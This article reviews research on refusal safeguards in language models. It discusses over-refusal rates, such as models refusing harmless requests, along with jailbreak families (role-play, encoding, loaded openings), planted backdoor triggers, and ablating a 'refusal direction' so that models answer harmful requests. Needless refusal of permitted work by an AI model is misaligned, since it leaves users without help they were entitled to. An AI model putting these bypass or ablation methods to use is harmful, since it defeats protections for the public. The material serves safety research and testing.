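# Robustness of Trained Safeguards to Many Distinct Triggers

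## What it means for a safeguard to have many triggers

A safeguard in an AI system is a trained behaviour or component meant to stop the system from giving harmful help. The best-known safeguard is refusal. A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude will normally decline to help with a burglary because its developer trained it to. Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as a guard model, which is a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs.

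Developers train models to refuse using a finite set of examples. Users write in whatever language, spelling, format or fictional frame they like, and some choose an unusual form hoping the model will not refuse. A safeguard therefore has to act on far more kinds of input than its training set contained. Whether it does depends on which features of the input trigger it.

### How refusal training works

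A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and then through instruction training, where it learns to do what users ask. Refusal training comes on top and needs two piles of examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual objective like this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

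The first sum runs over harmful requests $x_h$, each paired with a refusal $y_r$, and the second over benign requests $x_b$, each paired with an ordinary answer $y_a$. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the target reply a low probability, and each training step adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two sums, from 0, where only the answers count, to 1, where only the refusals count.

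The training data can be simple. The training set in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) has two harmless requests for every harmful one. It pairs each harmful request with one of twenty stock refusal sentences, chosen at random so that the model does not fix on a single wording. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reply and receives a score for it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used this method with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and drew a tenth of the harmless ones from a test set of requests that models tend to refuse wrongly.

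Models trained only on refusals quickly learn to refuse harmless requests too. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five Arabic-capable models this way. Three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. When the researchers added helpful answers to the training data, the best versions refused roughly 90–93% of harmful requests and 14–23% of harmless ones. No single mix suited every model. With 95% helpful examples, one model refused 92.4% of harmful requests and another only 79.0%.

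The harmless set forces the model to distinguish between requests, but the loss formula has no term for harm. Any feature that separates the harmless set from the harmful one will lower the loss, whether it is the purpose of the request, an alarming word, or the writing style of the person who compiled the harmful set.

### Three things called a trigger

The input features that the model learns to use are activating triggers, which set off the safeguard whether or not the request is harmful. A trigger can be a stated wish to hurt someone or an innocent phrase that appeared often in the harmful training requests. Xue and colleagues use "refusal trigger" more narrowly, for the harmless wording that remains when the openly harmful part of a training request is removed.

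A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of presenting a harmful request so that the safeguard does not act. Bypasses that share a method, such as role-play, encoding or translation, form an attack family.

The third sense comes from research on sabotage. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a phrase that someone has deliberately trained a model to respond to. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the question opens with the words "Quartz ledger" and the target reply agrees with the user's mistake. After training, the model answers correctly unless those two words appear, in which case it agrees with a user who says that the capital of Peru is Quito. Planted triggers are useful for studying safeguards because the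 experimenter knows how many there are and what each one does, which nobody knows for bypasses.

Because "trigger" covers all of these cases, "blocking a trigger" has two opposite meanings. Blocking an activating trigger removes a cause of refusal, so the model refuses less, while blocking a bypass closes a way around refusal, so the model refuses more. Suppose an experiment finds that blocking one trigger also blocks many others. If the triggers are bypasses, the result is encouraging, because one repair protects against attacks that nobody trained on. If they are activating triggers, a single change to the model may have disabled refusal generally. A planted trigger that turns refusal off is a bypass, and one that turns refusal on is an activating trigger.

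### Why bypasses exist: the 2023 account

The classic explanation of bypasses comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models available, and proposed two causes.

Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for a conflict within a model's training. The same model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by breaking a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way, and the other two objectives may then outweigh refusal. Wei and colleagues checked that the conflict mattered, and not merely the extra text, by varying an attack that dictated how the reply should open. The attack succeeded on 22% of harmful requests to GPT-4 with a loaded opening and on 6% with a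 neutral one.

Mismatched generalization is a gap in what safety training covers. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. For example, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read encoded requests, and its replies were useless to an attacker. GPT-4's ability to read them made it vulnerable, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests under one encoding attack.

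The two causes, gaps in coverage and conflicts between objectives, call for different repairs. Training on more examples of the missing form might fill a gap, but it would not obviously resolve a conflict. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would fix neither. Their evidence was indirect because they could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. If an idea helps people design attacks, that is some evidence for it, but it falls well short of showing what happens inside the model.

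Later papers still sort attacks by these two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) adds a third, lack of robustness, for areas that safety training covered with too few examples to withstand small changes in the input. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, a 2026 defence paper, keeps the original two. Researchers also still find gaps in coverage. Zbib and colleagues trained five models on Modern Standard Arabic and tested them on Arabizi (Arabic typed in Latin letters). Refusal of harmful requests rose in all five, but none reached 90% and three stayed below 55%.

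In 2023, Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role-play. They reported that role-play attacks on it succeeded 0% of the time, though their results table shows 9% for one variant. The best of these attacks worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests in their main test set, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried got an answer out of Claude. Claude also refused a harmless control request when it was presented in the same role-play format. The training seems to have closed a bypass by turning role-play into an activating trigger.

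### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The standard measure of a bypass is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Different studies can use the term to mean different things.

Part of the trouble is how successes are counted. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish rates based on one attempt per request from rates that count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, then at least one of $K$ attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, the number of attempts in one study they re-examined, this is 98%. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model with no bypass, sampled fifty fairly random replies to each, and got at least one "success"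 on 83% of the requests. They note that some of the requests were not really harmful, which inflates the figure further.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic judges from the research literature on the same replies from two models. For one attack, the judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Which model looked weaker depended on the judge. Some judges count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a useless or joking answer counts the same as a dangerous one.

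Evaluating a safeguard also requires measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests often increase together. Anthropic reported that on cyber-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refuses more. For a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to let its classifiers keep blocking some harmless uses as a safety margin. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that an open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

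Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the test set. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent harmless requests from several collections to six current models. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of requests from XSTest, an older collection, and between 15.2% and 45.2% from the newer FalseReject, which is built to be harder. The component that refuses can also vary. Across all the requests Jordan sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, including harmful ones, about half of the refusals came from a separate classifier, and those requests never reached the model. A test of the whole product would count these as refusals by the model, although refusal training had no part in them.

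### The transfer table

Researchers need more than one attack success rate to see what a repair does beyond its target. They can arrange the rates in a transfer table, with a row for each thing the model was trained on and a column for each thing it was tested on. Transfer is the change in attack success rate in a column that the training did not target.

In a hypothetical case with three attack families, A, B and C, the developer trains the model on examples from A and then tests it against all three again.

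| | A | B | C | Mean | Best single family | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| After training on A | 5% | 45% | 48% | 33% | 48% | 73% |

Family A has nearly stopped working. B succeeds slightly less often, which is weak positive transfer, and C succeeds more often, which is negative transfer. The mean success rate has fallen by a third, but publishing only that figure would overstate the developer's progress, because attackers do not choose a family at random. An attacker who knows which family works best switches from A to C and still succeeds 48% of the time, down from 60%.

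An attacker who tries all three families on each request does better still. If the families succeed independently, the chance that at least one works after training is 1 − (0.95 × 0.55 × 0.52), or about 73%, down from 88% before training. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the three families broke the same requests as far as possible, trying them all would gain nothing over C alone, and the rate would be 48%. If they broke entirely different requests, it would be 98%. A tester has to record which requests each family breaks, because the combined rate can't be calculated from the three separate rates alone.

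A full table would also have rows for training on B and on C, and at least one column for harmless requests. Without that column, a model that refused every request would score best. The table need not be symmetric, because training on A may help against B even when training on B does not help against A.

Experiments have found both negative and positive transfer. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), safety training on some types of prompt made models more vulnerable to most of the untrained types. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, built such a table for planted triggers and found that training a model to ignore one trigger often weakened others they had not targeted.

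Results that differ this much raise the question of whether many triggers activate one internal switch for refusal or the model has learned separate habits that produce similar sentences. A shared switch would make both broad repair and broad failure possible. Blocking one route may weaken the others, leave them unchanged or, as with family C, strengthen them. A table also covers only the families that someone thought to include, and an attacker can use one that is missing.

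## Theory: robustness to several attacks at once, and estimating what has not been found

In the transfer table, training against family A made family C more effective. A developer would want to know whether better training could have avoided this. The most relevant theory comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "7" to a picture. A small change to the picture, often one a person wouldn't notice, can make a classifier give the wrong label. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered pictures and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. This protects against the kind of change used in training but sometimes makes the classifier more vulnerable to other kinds.

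In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, in one simple setting, a single classifier cannot resist several kinds of change to its input at once.

### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

The proof concerns two attacks. In an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the attacker may change every pixel, but each by no more than a fixed amount. In an $\ell_1$ attack, the limit is on the total change, so the attacker can concentrate all of it on a few pixels.

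The setting replaces pictures with lists of numbers. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

The feature $x_0$ is strong because it usually equals the label. The other features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is a tiny distance $\eta$ from zero and has the same sign as the label. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all of them is informative.

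With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.02$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, a classifier that uses only $x_0$ is right 95% of the time. One that adds up the weak features is right about 98% of the time, because the sum averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who may shift each feature by 0.04 defeats the second classifier by moving the average of the sum from +200 to −200, but cannot turn an $x_0$ of +1 into −1. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 defeats the first classifier by flipping $x_0$, but can move the sum by only 2.

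The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. Write $\mathcal{R}(f;S)$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ when the attacker makes the most damaging change in the set $S$. If $S_\infty$ allows a change of $2\eta$ per feature and $S_1$ allows a total change of 2, then for any $f$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathcal{R}(f;S_\infty) + \mathcal{R}(f;S_1)\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that ignored its input and always answered +1 would do just as well.

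The proof works by making two examples with different labels look alike. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker takes an example labelled +1 and shifts all the weak features, so that $x_0$ points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. The $\ell_1$ attacker produces the same pattern from an example labelled −1 by flipping $x_0$. The two altered examples follow the same probability distribution, so any classifier outputs +1 equally often on both, and any accuracy it gains on one it loses on the other. The same holds with all the signs reversed. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and stronger attacks could only lower the total.

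Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ changes paired with small rotations and shifts of the image. They cautioned that their data are much simpler than real images, so the theorem does not show that the conflict is inevitable in practice.

### Worst-case, average and union training

To look for the trade-off in real data, Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. They compared two ways of training against several attacks $A_1,\dots,A_n$. In worst-case training, the developer runs every attack on each picture and trains on the altered picture with the highest loss. In average training, the developer trains on all the altered pictures:

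$$\text{worst-case: } \min_\theta \sum_i \max_k \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A_k(x_i)), y_i\big) \qquad \text{average: } \min_\theta \sum_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A_k(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

Their MNIST experiment used $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. The $\ell_2$ attack limits the straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture. Three classifiers, each trained against one of these attacks, correctly labelled 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% of pictures respectively under the attack they were trained against. If training against several attacks involved no trade-off between them, a single classifier could have reached at most 71.8% against an attacker who could choose any of the three. Against that attacker, worst-case training reached 52.4% and average training reached 49.9%.

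Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking. Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel affects the loss. If the loss is flat around each picture, the gradient gives no direction, so these attacks can fail even when the classifier is not robust. The MNIST classifiers had a flat loss because they ignored pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black, so a tiny change to one of them did nothing, although a larger change would have crossed the threshold and changed the answer. The classifier trained only on $\ell_\infty$ changes seemed to resist $\ell_2$ changes too, with 78.1% accuracy under a gradient-based attack, but its accuracy was only 14.0% under an attack that used no gradients.

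Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, kept the worst-case goal but improved the search for the worst picture. Worst-case training runs each attack separately to the end and then picks the most damaging result. Their union training builds a single altered picture step by step. At each step the algorithm tries a move of every type and keeps the one that raises the loss most, so the search can switch between types along the way. They scored all three methods against an attacker who could use any of the three types:

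| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| Average | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| Union | 58.4% | 47.0% |

Worst-case training beat average training on one dataset and lost to it on the other. Its results also depended heavily on the training settings, exceeding 40% robust accuracy on MNIST in only a tenth of those that Maini and colleagues tried. Poor training therefore explains some of the apparent trade-off, but not all of it, since their single-attack classifiers implied a ceiling of 69.2% on MNIST.

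More recently, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of 21 attacks, including simulated fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression, in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They took a classifier that already resisted $\ell_\infty$ changes, trained it briefly against individual attacks and measured how its accuracy changed under the others. The result was a transfer table for images. Training against pixel-level attacks such as $\ell_\infty$ improved resistance to most of the fog-like distortions, but training against most of those distortions reduced resistance to pixel-level attacks. Over the whole table, losses in accuracy outweighed gains.

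Wang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to parameter drift, in which training on one attack moves the classifier's weights too far from the values that worked against earlier attacks. To limit drift, they pick one attack at each training step, favouring attacks whose recent use also lowered the loss on others. They report better overall robustness than earlier methods, with little computation. Drift is a more hopeful explanation than the one in the theorem, because a developer can reduce it.

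Researchers do not agree on how to score such classifiers. *S2O* (2026), which reports the best result to date on CIFAR-10 against three attack types, counts a picture as correct only if the classifier resists all three. *Generalist++* (2025) averages two accuracies and calls the result "union". A classifier could score 50% on that measure even if it misclassified every picture under one attack or the other.

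An attacker can also combine attacks on the same picture. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed a partial rotation with a partial $\ell_\infty$ change, the accuracy of a classifier trained against both fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10.

### Does the trade-off apply to refusal?

The theorem assumes that the attacker can make examples with different labels indistinguishable. Most bypasses cannot do that to a harmful request, because the model has to understand the request to answer it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave useless replies to encoded requests that it could not understand. If a model can recover the request well enough to help, it has, in principle, the information it needs to refuse.

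The exception is a request whose harm depends on facts outside the text. A locksmith and a burglar can send the same question about a lock, and someone can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. As in the proof, the same input then has two different right answers, so no amount of training on the text alone will make the model right in both cases.

The proof also assumes attacks on both labels, but people disguise harmful requests as harmless ones and hardly ever do the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh did not treat this one-sided case, but it is easy to work out in their setting. Let +1 mean "harmful", and let the model refuse if either $x_0$ or the sum of the weak features indicates harm. With the numbers used above, an attacker who picks the better of the two attacks for each request gets only about 7% of harmful requests through, but the model also refuses about 7% of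 harmless requests. The conflict is now between robustness and over-refusal instead of between two kinds of robustness. However, an attacker who applies both attacks at full strength to the same request gets about 98% of harmful requests through.

A large model may also be able to recognise the form of an attack. Tramèr and Boneh noticed that rotating a CIFAR10 picture leaves black areas at its edges, so a program could detect the rotation and pass the picture to a classifier trained on rotated pictures. Their own classifiers did not learn to do this. Encoded text is also easy to spot. A model could decode the text and judge the request inside, or refuse all encoded text, much as Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request in a role-play format.

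Text is also harder to defend than images because image attacks have exact limits, within which a developer can search for the worst case. No one has defined such limits for the ways of phrasing a request. Translation, for example, changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that even within one known family of attacks, a reported success rate may reflect only one configuration. "Worst-case" training for a language model therefore means training against the worst of the attacks on the developer's list.

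The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a model must become weaker against role-play to resist encoding. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, safety training on some types of prompt made a model more vulnerable to others. Drift may be the cause of such results, and a different training method might avoid it. The warning about gradient masking does still apply, because a model trained against an automated attacker may learn to defeat that attacker's search while remaining vulnerable to a better attacker.

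### Estimating the share of bypasses nobody has found

All of these training methods start from a list of attacks, and a tester would like to know how much the list is missing. In 1953, I. J. Good published a statistical tool for estimating this. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts how it came out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

Suppose a tester has collected $n$ successful bypasses and sorted them into kinds, and that $f_1$ of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

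$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 8 kinds appear exactly once among 200 successes, the estimate is 8/200, or 4%. This is reasonable because each of those 8 successes would have been a new kind to someone who had seen only the other 199.

The 4% is a share of successes, so if the 200 successes took 4,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 0.2%. The estimate also doesn't give the number of missing kinds, since one moderately common kind or hundreds of rare ones could make up the 4%. A common rough estimate of that number is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If 4 kinds appeared twice, this gives 8 undiscovered kinds.

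*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimates to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. In one example, a fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs through an image-reading library in 12 hours without a crash. The inputs had exercised thousands of different paths through the library's code, 447 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. This is also an estimated ceiling on the chance of a first crash, because Böhme counted any crashing path as new. Twelve hours later, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

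On average, the Good–Turing estimate is slightly too high, which is safer than being too low. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends it to software developers for that reason. A single estimate can still easily be too low. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate reached or exceeded the true value only 53% of the time.

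A guarantee takes far more data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound from McAllester and Ortiz that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the true unseen share $U$ satisfies

$$\left|U - \frac{f_1}{n}\right| \le \frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

With 200 successes and 95% confidence, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the tester who estimated 4% can rule out only values above about 40%. Cutting the margin to 4 points would take roughly 16,000 successes.

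That bound also assumes that the tester fixed the sample size in advance. In practice, testers watch the results and stop when they look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. In a trial on records of real sessions with AI coding agents, it took 3,045 sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

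The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. It is 100% if the tester treats every wording as its own kind, since all 200 successes are then one-offs, but it can fall to zero if the tester sorts them into a few broad families and no family appears only once. Li and colleagues suggest, as one option, calling a failure new if the existing fixes would not have stopped it. Under this rule, two bypass wordings belong to the same kind when the repair for one also blocks the other, so the count takes transfer into account. A kind that has turned up only once or twice may still be poorly covered, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to kinds with too few examples for reliable performance.

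### When a search finds nothing

Even when a search finds no bypass, the tester can put an upper bound on how often random tries succeed. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 tries without a success, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%.

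This limit is weaker than it may sound, because at a rate of 0.3%, another 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million failed tries in a row.

The rule of three doesn't use all the information in failed attempts. A model that refuses a request once might still answer it one time in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability for each query in a small test, looked at how the highest values grew as they added queries, and extrapolated to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

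### Attackers who search differently

Good–Turing and the rule of three apply only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. Böhme similarly argues that statistical claims from fuzzing cover only inputs that the fuzzer could have generated.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 random prompts and none succeeds. The program that writes the prompts uses a certain rare language once in 100,000 prompts, and harmful requests in that language work 90% of the time. The language adds only 0.0009% to the success rate that the tester is measuring, so the upper limit of 0.3% on that rate can be correct even though an attacker who uses the language usually succeeds. The Good–Turing estimate fails in the same way, since attackers may prefer the kinds of bypass that the tester's method seldom produces.

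A tester can correct for a known difference between testing and real use. Li and colleagues weight each result by how much more common its input is in real use than in testing, provided that this ratio is known and has an upper limit. If no unseen kind is more than ten times as common among attackers as in the tests, a true unseen share of 4% in testing becomes at most 40% among attackers. But developers rarely know what attackers will try, and the ratio has no limit for a language that the tests never include. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose, for ordinary software, drawing the sample from real users. This gives the right figure for those users, but few of them are trying to break the system.

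Planted triggers are an extreme case. *Assurance in Software Testing*, another 2018 paper by Böhme, describes file formats that begin with a fixed code, and a program does nothing interesting unless that code is correct. A planted phrase such as "Quartz ledger" works similarly. Random text would almost never contain it, but the person who planted it can use it on the first try.

Attackers can also adapt. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks need not follow the formula for repeated independent attempts. Under that formula, every attempt has the same chance of success, but an attacker who uses each refusal to revise the next attempt may be much more likely to succeed after 1,000 failures than at the start.

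## What switches refusal on inside the model

The estimates in the previous section come from sending the model requests and counting its responses. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that define it, researchers can also observe the computation and change it partway through. This lets them test whether refusal has one internal switch or several.

### How researchers find a refusal direction

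A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by an activation, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and each layer of the network adds to the numbers in that list. An activation is therefore a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much research on model internals assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that points further along the direction express the concept more strongly.

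To find a direction for refusal, a researcher runs the model on requests it refuses and requests it answers. The researcher averages the activations for each set, at the same layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} x(t)$$

Here $R$ is the set of refused requests, $A$ is the set of answered requests, and $x(t)$ is the activation for request $t$. Details specific to one request mostly average out, but anything that consistently separates the two sets remains, and that may include more than refusal.

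Adding the direction to the activations of a harmless request tests whether it is enough to cause refusal. Ablating it tests whether the model needs it in order to refuse. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one, ablation subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

In two dimensions, with $\hat r = (1, 0)$, ablation turns the activation $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. If the model then answers harmful requests that it used to refuse, the removed component helped cause the refusals.

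Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, ablating a single direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga and described the information as potentially dangerous.

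These results show that each model has at least one direction that controls refusal, but not that it has only one. Arditi and colleagues chose each direction from many candidates because it worked well in both tests, and they described their result as an existence proof. They computed the directions from harmful and harmless requests, so they acknowledged that these might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but sorts the requests by whether the model refused them.

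### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A user may ask a text-only model to transcribe a recording, or leave out information the model needs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these refusals share a direction with refusals of harmful requests. It uses 11 sets of requests drawn from four datasets. Six sets involve safety or content rules, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that are incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were a person. The last comes from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar.

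For each set, they computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 requests that called for refusal and 32 that did not. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma, similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were close, at 0.92, while those for XSTest and incomplete requests were almost at right angles, at −0.06. The spread is not due to chance, because new samples of requests from the same category gave directions with average similarities of 0.96 or more.

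The similarity between refusal directions depends on the dataset the requests came from as well as the kind of refusal. The direction for requests beyond Gemma's abilities had a similarity of 0.69 with a safety direction from the same dataset, but only 0.30 with one from another dataset.

When Joad and colleagues amplified the directions, the differences almost disappeared. They tested 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, strong amplification made the model refuse at least 88% of the harmful requests and 85% of the harmless ones. Both exceptions used the direction for incomplete requests.

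The wording of the refusal did change with the direction. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, a model pushed along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it did not understand. When pushed along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it replied that it was an AI and could not steal. Under this second push, all of Gemma's refusals cited the model's nature or abilities. The pattern was weaker in other models. In Llama, the most common reason under the same push was safety, at 48%.

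### Why amplification hides differences

When moving activations along different directions has nearly identical effects on refusal, this looks like strong evidence for a single switch, because a single switch could produce that result. Suppose refusal depends on one axis $u$, and an estimated direction $d$ has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Moving an activation two units along $d$ moves it one unit along $u$, so a poor estimate works as well as a perfect one if the activation moves twice as far.

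Ablation requires $d$ to be more closely aligned with $u$ than amplification does. If the model's refusal signal lies entirely along $u$, removing a $d$ with a similarity of 0.5 leaves $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75%, of the signal. Even with a similarity of 0.9, 19% remains. A single axis could therefore produce 11 directions that all cause refusal when amplified, even if removing most of them doesn't prevent it.

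The results at lower strengths partly fit this account. Directions from the safety sets took effect at lower strengths than the others, but the directions also differed in selectivity. At one medium strength in Gemma, all 11 directions brought refusal of harmful requests to between 91% and 99%, while over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. The directions had nearly identical effects only at strengths high enough to make the model refuse almost everything.

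### What ablation removes

For the ablation test, Joad and colleagues pooled requests of all 11 kinds and measured the share of refusals that turned into answers. In Gemma, the share was 4% or less for ten of the 11 directions. In Qwen, it was less than 13% for eight directions, but 48%, 60% and 74% for the other three. In Llama, it ranged from 14% to 39%. Llama's figures may be too high, because an appendix describes its test requests as ones that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may have answered some of them even without ablation.

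The main text contrasts these figures with a direction built from all 11 kinds, which it credits with flipping 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. This would be good evidence for a component common to every kind of refusal. However, the detailed tables in the appendix attribute the same three numbers to other directions. The Qwen figure belongs to a direction built from a selection of requests from one safety dataset, WildGuardMix. The Llama and Gemma figures belong to the best of five directions from a filtered mixture of kinds. The plain mixture did much worse:

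| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, the safety set among the 11 | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| WildGuardMix, a separate selection | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Plain mixture of all 11 kinds, mean of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Filtered mixture, mean of five samples | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |

Variety therefore does not explain why a direction is effective. Two directions from the same safety dataset gave opposite results, and one of them beat the plain mixture in every model. Luck in sampling also mattered. In Qwen, the share of refusals flipped by the five plain mixtures ranged from 17% to 64%.

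In the same tables, ablating the direction from WildGuardMix, one of the 11 sets, removed very little refusal on the pooled test. This complicates the main text's statement that removing "the safety direction" makes safety refusals collapse. That statement is based on a separate test, with 47 harmful and 47 harmless requests for each kind. In that test, ablating a safety direction cut refusal of hate speech to between 0% and 11% in the three models. The models still refused between 11% and 49% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as a person.

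On the pooled test, the more effective WildGuardMix direction also flipped a larger share of refusals based on safety or content rules than of other refusals, but the gap varied by model. The shares were 96% and 25% in Gemma, and 92% and 76% in Qwen. One direction can thus flip most of a model's safety refusals and, in some models, most of its other refusals too.

### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues looked for parts shared by the 11 directions using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as requests for harassment or for audio transcription.

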